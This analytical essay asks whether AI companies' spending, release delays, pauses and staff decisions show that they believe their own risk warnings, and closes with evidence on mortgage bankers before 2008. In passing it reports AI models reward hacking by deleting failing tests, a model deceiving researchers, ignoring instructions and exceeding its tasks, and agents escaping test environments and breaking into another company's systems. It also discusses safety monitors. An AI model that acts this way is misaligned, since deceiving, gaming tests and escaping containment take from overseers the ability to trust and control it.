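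Nearly everything known about developers' private conduct comes from anecdotes, which are heavily selected. Reporters are more likely to write about an engineer who looks at remote land than one who renovates a kitchen. People who resign explain their reasons publicly, while those who stay often can't speak freely. Qureshi introduces a podcast with an interviewer who has had long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading labs. The researchers' motives included real optimism, fear of ending up in a "permanent underclass", and a belief in building humanity's worthy successor. Anonymity probably made them more candid, but outsiders can't check their answers, and researchers who agree to such conversations may be unusual.

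A better survey would draw names at random from the companies' payrolls and include people who had recently left. Respondents would first estimate the probability of a defined outcome by a fixed date, then answer questions about saving, emergency supplies, plans for children, share sales and job offers they had turned down. The survey would also need a comparison group of engineers of similar age and pay at companies that don't build AI, because rich young people in San Francisco may make unusual choices for other reasons. An independent body would have to collect the answers and keep them from employers.

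Researchers could start some of this work without the companies' help. Large American employers must file public reports on their retirement plans, which show employees' total contributions. Those totals would show if large numbers of employees were refusing to save, though the legal limit on contributions would hide smaller changes.

The most useful step would be to survey the same people every year and see whether their behavior changes when their estimates do. In the simple saving model, someone whose estimate rose from 5 to 25 percent should cut their saving by a little under a fifth. A pay rise or a new baby could easily change their saving by more than that, so the survey would need thousands of participants to detect the effect.

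## How much goes to safety

A company can't also use the chips and researchers it devotes to safety to get ahead of its rivals, so its budget should be a better guide to its priorities than its employees' savings are. But it is hard to decide what counts as safety spending, because the same work often makes a model both safer and easier to sell.

A company with no fear of extinction would still pay to get rid of reward hacking, in which a model scores well in training without doing what its makers intended. A coding model that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug annoys customers today, and the same behavior in a far more capable model could be dangerous.

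OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking as an alignment problem and describes alignment, monitoring and security as the company's three safeguards. These three together make a reasonable broad definition of safety. A narrow definition would include only the work that is mainly useful if AI becomes much more capable.

| Work | Narrow | Broad | Commercial reason to do it |
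|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI smarter than people | Yes | Yes | Small for now |
| Tests for deception and hidden goals | Yes | Yes | Fewer embarrassing releases |
| Training models to be honest and follow instructions | No | Yes | Customers want it |
| Filters against misuse | No | Yes | Fewer lawsuits |
| Monitoring AI agents at work | No | Yes | Fewer costly accidents |
| Isolating models from other networks | No | Yes | Protects data and trade secrets |

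Spending under the narrow definition is better evidence of what a developer believes, because commercial motives explain less of it. The broad definition is more useful for judging how safe the models are, since a good monitoring system can stop a disaster whatever the company's reason for building it.

### OpenAI's 20 percent

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI smarter than all humans combined. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, mostly time on specialized chips, and every team in an AI company wants more of it.

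Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded the team and reassigned the roughly 25 remaining members. OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, so the team was about 3 percent of the staff, although other employees also worked on safety. Fortune (2024) listed eight researchers who left the company after Sutskever and Leike, including the co-founder John Schulman.

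Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, including the spare capacity that researchers can ask for between quarterly budgets. Five of the six said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and then lost his influence. The sixth said the problems went back to the beginning. All six were anonymous, but Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment.

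The promise was so vague that OpenAI could have given the team far less than 20 percent in the first year without breaking it. One source said that nobody had told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent at first and most of the total in the fourth year, which doesn't end until July 2027. The promise also covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute doubled every year, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of what it had four years later.

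These technicalities are a poor defense, because a company that planned to deliver most of the compute in the fourth year would have kept the team meant to use it.

Altman and Brockman replied to Leike that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work". They described relying more on testing the models under development and less on theories about future ones. This change may have been sensible, but it also moved OpenAI's idea of safety from the narrow definition toward the broad one, which has larger commercial benefits.

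In August 2026 OpenAI published a different 20 percent figure. It estimated that a new monitoring system uses roughly 20 percent as much compute as the inference it monitors (inference means running a model, not training it). Detectors check the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute. The system covers training and tests in which OpenAI's stronger models use tools, as well as all tool use by Astra, a model that OpenAI thought might have critical hacking abilities. *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it won't bill customers for the cost.

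This monitoring doesn't fulfill OpenAI's 2023 promise. If the monitored work used a tenth of OpenAI's compute, monitoring would take 2 percent of the total. The monitoring is real spending on safety, but OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems a month earlier, and any company would pay to prevent a repeat.

### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic has published a more useful number: safety work took about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed in September 2026 that AI companies report how they divide their compute, and gave some of the company's own figures.

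Safety's share of all Anthropic's compute is smaller. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) calculates from the prospectus that serving paying customers accounted for at most 27 to 38 percent of Anthropic's spending on compute. If everything else was research and the week in July was typical, safety took roughly 4 percent of the total.

Compute is only part of a research budget, and safety may need more people and fewer chips than other research. Suppose that compute makes up 70 percent of the budget and staff the other 30, and that 20 percent of the staff work on safety. Safety's 6 percent of the compute and 20 percent of the staff would then add up to about 10 percent of the budget. The staff numbers are invented, but the example shows that the 6 percent could understate Anthropic's effort considerably.

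The figure could also overstate safety's share, since Anthropic chose both the week and the definition of safety. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen (2026) propose a stricter system, in which companies log the chips, model and purpose of every computing job and then publish the totals. They argue that companies could game a basic version, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough to verify a large change, such as their example of a cut in capability research from 66 percent of compute to 20 percent. But if they mean 6 percent of all compute, the error could be larger than Anthropic's whole safety share.

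Anthropic's legal form would allow it to spend more on safety. According to its registration statement, it is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects and against the responsible development of AI. This duty sets no minimum for safety spending. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety so that it sounds like a normal business.

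Outside grants could add to what the companies spend themselves. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience", without saying how it would divide the money. OpenAI compared AI resilience to the cybersecurity that protects banks, hospitals and power grids, so even that share could go largely toward preventing ordinary harms. The $25 billion therefore can't count as spending on catastrophic risk.

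### How much would be enough?

Gan notes that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's share, measured by compute, would have to rise more than fivefold to meet that target. But "ethical use" could include work on bias and privacy, so a company could reach a third while doing little to reduce the risk of extinction.

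In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build AI and tries to calculate how much society should pay to make it less dangerous. The earlier *A.I. Dilemma* covered whether the benefits of AI are worth the risk. Jones starts from Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think the risk from AI is higher.

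In the model, people care only about themselves and spend part of their income on safety every year until a single moment when AI might kill everyone.

| Input | Main value | Range tried |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction without safety spending | 1% | 0–2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
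| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger | 10 | 5–20 |

Spending should rise until the last dollar costs people as much as it gains them. If s is the share of GDP that goes to safety each year, the main values put that point where

2^(10s) = 4.23 × (1 − s)².

The left side grows because each extra year's worth of GDP removes only half of the remaining removable risk. The right side shrinks because giving up income hurts more as people have less of it. The 4.23 combines the removable risk, the speed at which money reduces it, and the value of the rest of a person's life, which is about 122 years' worth of consumption after ten years of aging and discounting. The two sides are equal when s is 15.8 percent, and the risk then falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

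When Jones changes one input at a time, the best amount to spend ranges from 5.9 to 29.5 percent of GDP. When he draws the inputs at random 10 million times, the average is 8.1 percent, and in a third of the draws the best amount is zero. Jones calls the average "stunning" and concludes that spending at least 1 percent is usually justified.

But the main answer fails a simple check. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs about $134,000 per person, at Jones's figure of $85,000 a year. It lowers each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 if a life is worth $10 million. So people would pay four times what they got back. The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in this version of the paper, dated March 2025. The equation measures the benefit in years of consumption but weighs it against one year of sacrifice, when the spending lasts for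 ten. Counting all ten years divides the 4.23 by ten and changes the results drastically:

| Case | Jones's equation | All ten years counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% risk (main case) | 15.8% | 0% |
| 2% risk | 23.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, lives worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0% |
| 1% risk, caring about one future generation | 29.5% | 4.9% |
| 10% risk | 39.5% | 15.8% |

The last row uses Hubinger's estimate of a 10 percent risk over ten years, which isn't one of Jones's cases. With the correction, a selfish society should spend nothing on safety until the risk reaches about 2.4 percent, but at Hubinger's estimate it should spend about a sixth of its income. The corrected model is therefore a strong argument for spending on safety only to people who think the risk is large, including the developers who say it is.

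All these figures depend on how effectively spending reduces risk, which nobody knows. Jones's main value for this implies that the first $29 billion, a thousandth of American GDP, would remove less than a thousandth of the removable risk. If the first few billion dollars are much more effective than that, some spending would be worthwhile even at a risk of 1 percent.

Another estimate has a similar weakness. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) finds that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even if the risk is as low as LeCun expects. It concludes that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But the estimate assumes that the payment removes the risk completely, which no research program can guarantee.

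These are also targets for a whole society. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion a year, more than four times Anthropic's current revenue, so no AI company could pay it alone. Jones ends by asking whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

Gan's model is closer to a decision a company could make. A lab begins with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety and 45 percent serving customers. It takes 18 months to build AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75 percent chance of losing control in the process. If the lab raises the safety share to 14.8 percent by taking compute from customers, the chance falls to 58 percent. If it takes the same total from customers but does more of the safety work early, the chance falls to 51 percent. If the initial risk is 25 percent instead, early safety work cuts it to 14 percent. Customers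 lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

The gains are large partly because Gan optimistically assumes that a 12-month pause with ordinary safety work would cut the 75 percent to 40 percent. The assumption about compute is more modest. In the model, nearly tripling the safety compute speeds up learning by only about 36 percent.

### Why a worried company might spend little

Disbelief in their own warnings would explain why Anthropic's leaders spend so little on safety, but the 6 percent figure alone doesn't prove it. In the corrected version of Jones's model, someone who privately put the risk at 1 percent would spend nothing on safety, whatever they said in public.

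A shortage of useful projects could also explain low spending on safety. Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence, and more chips may not produce one. But with a 10 percent risk and Jones's other values, spending nothing is right only if a whole year's GDP would remove less than about 15 percent of the removable risk, which is an extremely pessimistic assumption. The Superalignment team's experience also counts against this explanation, at least at OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. The team had ambitious ideas that it couldn't pursue for lack of compute, according to one of Kahn's sources, while the company was refusing its requests.

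The more likely reason is that most of the harm would fall on people outside the company, which leads even sincere developers to spend too little on safety. Competition makes this worse. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. On that reading, every chip Anthropic moves from that work to safety would seem to threaten its survival.

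Even companies that believe their own warnings have a strong reason to underspend on safety, so a low safety budget is only weak evidence of disbelief. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team is stronger evidence, because the company said how much computing power it thought the problem deserved and then refused the team's much smaller requests. The refusals could reflect a race with competitors or a power struggle as easily as disbelief, but they show that OpenAI put other uses of the same chips ahead of safety.

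### Can capability research count as safety?

Developers reply that they need strong models to do good safety research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that an automated AI researcher, which the company hopes to build by March 2028, "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". Such a system could help solve alignment and defend against dangerous AI agents. OpenAI adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable in itself.

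The reply is partly right. Researchers can't test for a kind of deception that no existing model can carry out, and OpenAI's new monitoring system already relies on AI investigators. But the same reasoning could justify any safety budget, however small, since every dollar spent on making models more capable would count as a contribution to safety.

A fairer test is how much automated research goes to safety once the models can do safety work. Anthropic's figures allow a rough answer. AI-driven research took about 12 percent of its research compute in the July week, according to EconoTimes, while all safety work took 6 percent. So even if AI did all the safety work, about half of the compute for AI-driven research went to something else.

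Gan finds that safety work should usually come early, when it can protect against everything that follows. The exception is when stronger models make safety research more productive very quickly, as OpenAI hopes they will. Nobody has shown that productivity will rise fast enough, and a company that waits for it has to survive in the meantime.

A company that sincerely meant to wait could announce in advance the capability level at which it will move a stated share of its compute to safety. Uncertainty about how well safety research works is a poor excuse for not doing so. In Gan's tests, committing to fixed shares before knowing how well the research works made outcomes only slightly worse, unless the safety work also sped up capabilities.

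## What companies give up for safety

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model and Anthropic put off training its next one. The sacrifice in such decisions is easier to measure than the sacrifice in a safety budget, because rivals keep working while a company waits. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company that waits six weeks may lose half its lead.

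Companies also hold models back because the models work badly, might attract lawsuits or need more chips than the company has. A delay is good evidence of restraint only if a company that cared about nothing except profit would probably have released the model.

### OpenAI's cancelled model

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but canceled it. The company confirmed the cancellation on September 28 and said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

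The new model should have been much better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at working without human help, which is what business customers pay for. But OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only that month, and it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The visible loss was therefore a month or two of sales of a better product.

A purely commercial company might have made the same choice, since an agent that deceives its users is a bad product. But OpenAI was in a poor financial position to delay. 刘 (2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Some investors were disappointed that it was growing so much more slowly than Anthropic. The cancellation is mild evidence of restraint, but it would be stronger evidence if customers wouldn't have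 noticed the model's faults.

OpenAI also paused some of its training twice. The first pause, in late July, lasted two weeks and followed the attack on Hugging Face. It covered reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and the largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the second pause followed another escape from a test environment on September 20. These pauses reveal little about what OpenAI's leaders believe, because a company would have reason to pause after such incidents even if it had previously thought its systems were safe.

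刘 cites some online commenters who suspected that "paused for safety" could become the standard excuse for a training run that is going badly. Outsiders can't easily tell a real safety pause from such an excuse. For GPT-6.1 Astra there may be no difference, because a model that won't follow instructions is both unsafe and a failure.

OpenAI's handling of the earlier GPT-6 Astra is more informative about its safety policy. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra as the company's first model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, its highest danger rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The rating led OpenAI to add safeguards, which made the release more expensive, but the company still launched Astra the same month.

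### What Anthropic has held back

Anthropic's longest known delay ran from February 2026, when it first had its Mythos-class models, to June, when it had stronger safeguards against hacking and made them generally available. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. According to Constantin's *I take responsibility* (2026), Amodei thinks this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk" of a lead of several months.

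The lost revenue was probably large too. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter. If an earlier release had raised revenue by a tenth, four months of waiting would have cost about $1.5 billion at that rate. Most customers also couldn't use Mythos for about half the time it took a rival to catch up. By October, Anthropic was saying that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws.

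Commercial motives partly explain the Mythos delay. A wave of hacking with a new Claude model would have been terrible for Anthropic when it was about to sell shares, and keeping a model for selected partners makes it sound impressive. But four months is a long time for a company to give up most sales of its best product, and the delay is the best evidence of restraint among all these decisions.

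Amodei listed it as one of nine sacrifices in a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic from the advocacy group Encode AI. The list includes no cases where Anthropic declined to make a sacrifice. Another item is Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, which Amodei says are so strict that biologists joke about them and rivals use them as a selling point against Claude. The filters are a continuing disadvantage, and it is hard to see what Anthropic gains from annoying biologists if it doesn't take the danger seriously. Amodei also lists turning away firms under Chinese control. This gave up sales, but it fits the race explanation at least as well as restraint, because it denies help to competitors.

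Anthropic's six-week delay, one of the decisions Amodei announced on November 30, postponed pretraining of a new model from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, so this model doesn't exist yet. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, incorrectly treats the delay as holding up the release of an existing model.

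Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The pause delayed some launches and has no fixed end. The company also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. A profit-seeking company might have done both after its models broke into other organizations' systems over the summer. The limit on employees is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic takes the risks seriously, because customers never see what staff use and the company relies on its models to do research.

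The training delay didn't immediately cost Anthropic sales, because its current models stayed available, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. The delay would hurt Anthropic later if its next model arrives six weeks late and rivals' models don't. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead over another American company, and an eighth to a quarter of the 6 to 12 months by which Amodei thinks American models usually lead Chinese ones.

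However, a company loses less by delaying when its competitors are slowing down too. RogerDearnaley makes this point in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), observing that safety problems had set OpenAI back by about the same amount that autumn. If so, Anthropic may have given up little of its lead. That would fit the race explanation, under which a company slows down only when its rival does.

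Another commenter, Archimedes, asks whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. A third replies that an insider would probably expose such a trick. That offers some protection, but an employee would have to risk a great deal of money to do it, and the trick would be hard to expose if only part of the gap would have happened anyway. Anthropic's records of how it used its chips would settle the question. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has staff inside the company who might be able to see those records.

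Anthropic's shares rose after the announcement, making each founder more than $1 billion richer on paper, though the delay may not have caused the rise. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, mentions weekend rumors, unconfirmed by Anthropic, that its AI had found ways to defeat encryption. In any case, the delay couldn't reduce the amount Anthropic raised in its $81 billion offering, which it had completed before the announcement, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

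Besides time, Anthropic is giving up staff who build its models. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company moved dozens of technical employees from building models to alignment, security and safeguards in recent months, and is now moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads. If each person cost $2 million a year, 100 would cost $200 million, or about 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue. That is a trivial sum for the company, but good research leaders are scarce, and a company interested only in appearances could have moved junior staff instead.

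### How much time the delays buy

A decision can hurt a company and still do little for everyone else. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated how far Anthropic's measures would postpone various AI milestones. The group uses a computer model of how AI speeds up its own development to compare when milestones arrive with and without a given delay, and reports the median difference across a wide range of assumptions. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the latest version of the model themselves in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

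| Anthropic's measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |

On these figures, the training delay postpones danger by only about 6 percent of the delay's length, because Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can still improve their methods and existing models, and start the postponed run in January with better ideas. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay's effect.

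The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model, so the delays add up. It still doesn't slow research much, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only a little worse. The estimates of its effect assume that Anthropic keeps to the wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, but Amodei calls it an experiment, and it might become longer or end. 37 days is about a tenth of the extra year that Amodei had hoped slower development could provide.

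All four figures depend on the same model, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm them. They also don't measure whether the training delay would do what Amodei intends, which is to make the next model harder to steal and better aligned. Six weeks could be enough to fix a serious security flaw, even if the delay hardly changes when dangerous AI arrives. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

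What Anthropic gives up for safety is better evidence of its leaders' beliefs than how much the public benefits. The training delay makes the world only slightly safer, but it is reasonable evidence of sincerity because the company could lose a good part of its lead. Anthropic gives up less with the 14-day wait, but the wait also has less commercial value, because customers have no reason to care which model Anthropic's researchers use. Unless the company already spent two weeks testing each model before using it, the wait is hard to explain as anything except restraint or publicity.

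### A withdrawn promise and faster research

Anthropic's early safety policy included a promise to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In February 2026 the company removed its commitment to do this unilaterally. Amodei still says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders would find it almost impossible to show that the company had broken this new promise, because it depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe. They could have caught a breach of the old one, which tied a pause to conditions that Anthropic had set in advance.

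Anthropic seems to have given up restraint because of the race, and Johnson takes Amodei's November essay as a sign that the company won't hold back while competitors overtake it. Critics may call the promise lip service, and they could be right, but a company that never meant to keep its promise could have left it in place and ignored it. Removing it brought bad publicity, which suggests that Anthropic thought the promise might one day force it to stop.

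METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI helping with the research. At that rate, Anthropic could stop all progress for six weeks and, after six more weeks, be as far along as if it had kept to the old pace throughout.

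*Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (Jurkovic 2026) treats METR's assessment as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away. One reason is researcher Ryan Greenblatt's comparison with *AI 2027*, a scenario that already assumed extremely rapid progress. METR found a speed-up in AI research that the scenario doesn't reach until about March 2027. AI research actually reached it in October 2026, five months earlier. This is one forecaster's extrapolation, and progress on well-specified tasks may not carry over to work where it is unclear what counts as success. It still makes the February decision more important, because a promise to pause is most useful when progress is accelerating.

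METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that it understated the acceleration. This could have been an honest mistake, since Amodei says the speed-up began only around the summer. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Whatever the reason for the understatement, it is hard to reconcile with the hype explanation, because a company that wanted to frighten people into buying its products would have exaggerated how fast its AI was improving itself.

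We know about the understatement because Anthropic gave METR access. This was a real concession, because a company can't be sure what outside evaluators will say, and METR contradicted Anthropic within months. Days later, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically accelerating research, though it based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress. It is continuing that research, subject to the 14-day wait. We would expect a company that believed its warnings and felt free to act on them to slow down more than this, so the combination favors the race or gamble explanation.

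### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the firings had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

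Both accounts could be partly true, since a researcher can break a rule on confidential information while doing the safety work the company hired them for. The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treats employees who break the same rule for other reasons. The researchers' account becomes much more likely if OpenAI usually gives those employees a warning, and OpenAI's account becomes much more likely if it usually fires them.

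Five weeks later, OpenAI invited METR to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR as one of four organizations that will do this work, alongside Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. The protocols cover discussions with employees and ways to resolve disputes. The announcement would make sense if OpenAI had always wanted contact with evaluators to go through proper channels, or if it needed to repair its reputation after the firings.

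Even if OpenAI was within its rights, the dismissals hurt safety. The company lost three specialists, and their former colleagues may now hesitate to tell an evaluator something inconvenient. Evaluators who rely on employees to point out problems would then find fewer of them.

### Is Anthropic a safe company?

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the statement's organizers also cite the promise withdrawn in February. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. On the day of the listing, more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters, calling for a ban on self-improving AI, and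 Jacob Coxon spoke to them.

Anthropic argues in its defense that a careful company at the front makes the whole industry safer. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and distinguishes it from building safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. In his account, Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that attracts good researchers and sometimes customers, and competitors then copy it to win them back. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice persuaded them to join Anthropic. He says that once a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

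There is some evidence that safety practices spread from one AI company to another. Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September, and OpenAI had its own by November. But the White House had also recommended similar steps, so OpenAI may have been responding to the government. Practices also spread this way most easily when recruits and customers like them. It is much less clear that a practice everyone at the company would find painful, such as stopping development, could spread in the same way.

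Amodei admits that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but "also accelerates the field". Suppose AI would carry a 30 percent risk of catastrophe if Anthropic didn't exist. If its example makes other companies careful enough to remove 5 points of risk, and the competition it creates prevents safety research that would have removed 3 points, Anthropic has lowered the risk to 28 percent. If its example removes only 2 points and the same research is lost, Anthropic has raised the risk to 31 percent. Nobody has measured either effect. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so Anthropic is not alone in the practice its critics fear most. It is harder to say whether Anthropic encouraged the others, though Nolan reports that some safety researchers who have broken with the company think it did.

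OpenAI justifies building AI differently. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), published the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and Greg Brockman say the goal of empowering people is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to humans. Their argument relies on the benefits of AI and hardly at all on OpenAI being more careful than its competitors, so it is closer to the gamble explanation.

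The Center for AI Safety's statement is about whether Anthropic is safe, while Amodei argues that the world is safer with Anthropic than without it. These are partly different questions, and both could be right, since even the most careful AI company could still be dangerous.

The AI Safety Index supports this reading. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause on large AI experiments, publishes the index. For its December 2025 edition, the institute gathered evidence on 35 indicators in six areas from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of independent experts used that evidence to grade eight companies. Anthropic ranked first with a C+ overall, OpenAI also received a C+, and Google DeepMind received a C. No company did better than a D in existential safety, which includes planning for loss of control over very capable AI.

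The institute has a strong view about AI, and a company can improve its grade by publishing more documents without becoming any safer. The grades also predate every delay and dismissal of 2026. Still, Anthropic, which had the best overall grade in the industry, nearly failed on controlling superintelligence, a danger its leaders would fully share with everyone else. That low mark is consistent with Hubinger's later admission that the company had no plan for it.

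### What each decision suggests

| Decision | Cost to the company | Explanation it favors |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | Two weeks in July and August, then a second stop in September | None, since any company would react to an escape |
| OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | A month or two of sales of a better agent | Restraint, weakly |
| Anthropic holds back Mythos | Four months and perhaps over $1 billion | Restraint |
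| Anthropic pauses general releases | Some late launches, with no fixed end | Restraint, weakly |
| Anthropic delays training | At least six weeks, less if rivals are also slowing down | Restraint or race |
| Anthropic waits 14 days before research use | Slightly slower research | Restraint, or hype if the wait is mainly publicity |
| Anthropic moves over 100 staff to safety | Scarce senior researchers | Restraint |
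| Anthropic admits METR | A public contradiction of its own risk report | Restraint |
| Anthropic drops its unilateral pause commitment | Criticism, but more freedom to continue | Race |
| Anthropic uses AI to speed up AI research | None; it gains speed | Race or gamble |
| Anthropic's August report understates the speed-up | Some credibility | None clearly, but it counts against hype |
| OpenAI fires three safety researchers | Three specialists and some colleagues' trust | Lip service or race if the researchers are right, none if OpenAI is |

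## What bankers' own money did and did not prevent

AI developers have not yet lived through a disaster of the kind they warn about, so nobody can check whether sharing the danger made them more careful. Bankers have left better data on this question than any other group of producers who shared the losses from their own product. They have lived through several crashes, risking money rather than their lives, but often a great deal of it. Economists can trace what they bought, owned and sold before a crash.

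### Did mortgage bankers see the crash coming?

Before 2008, banks bought home loans by the thousand, bundled them and sold investors the right to the repayments. This business, called securitization, helped feed a housing boom. Across 20 American metropolitan areas, house prices doubled between 2000 and 2006, then fell by more than 30 percent. Many people concluded that the bankers had known the boom would end badly and had carried on for the bonuses.

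Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014), in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, tested this by looking at the bankers' own homes. They picked 400 mid-level managers from the attendance list of a securitization conference in Las Vegas in early 2006, and used public records to find the homes each had bought and sold. They did the same for two comparison groups: 400 stock analysts who worked for similar firms but didn't cover homebuilders, and 400 lawyers who were similar to the managers in age and location but didn't practice real estate law.

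A manager who expected a crash should have sold a home before it, or at least not bought a second one or moved somewhere more expensive. The manager's trades should also have turned out better than other people's. A manager who knew bonuses would soon stop should have bought a cheaper home for a given income.

| | Securitization managers | Stock analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes sold and not replaced, per 100 owners, 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
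| Second or more expensive homes bought, per 100 owners, 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| Average price paid as a multiple of income, 2004–2006 | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Return from trading homes, compared with keeping those owned in 2000 | −3.8 points | −2.0 points | −2.0 points |

The managers failed all four tests. After adjusting for age and for how many people already owned several homes, Cheng and colleagues found that the managers made about seven more of these purchases per 100 owners in 2005 than the analysts. Chance is very unlikely to explain that gap, though it could explain the smaller gap between managers and lawyers. The gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was bigger, than around New York, but the Californian comparison includes only 52 people.

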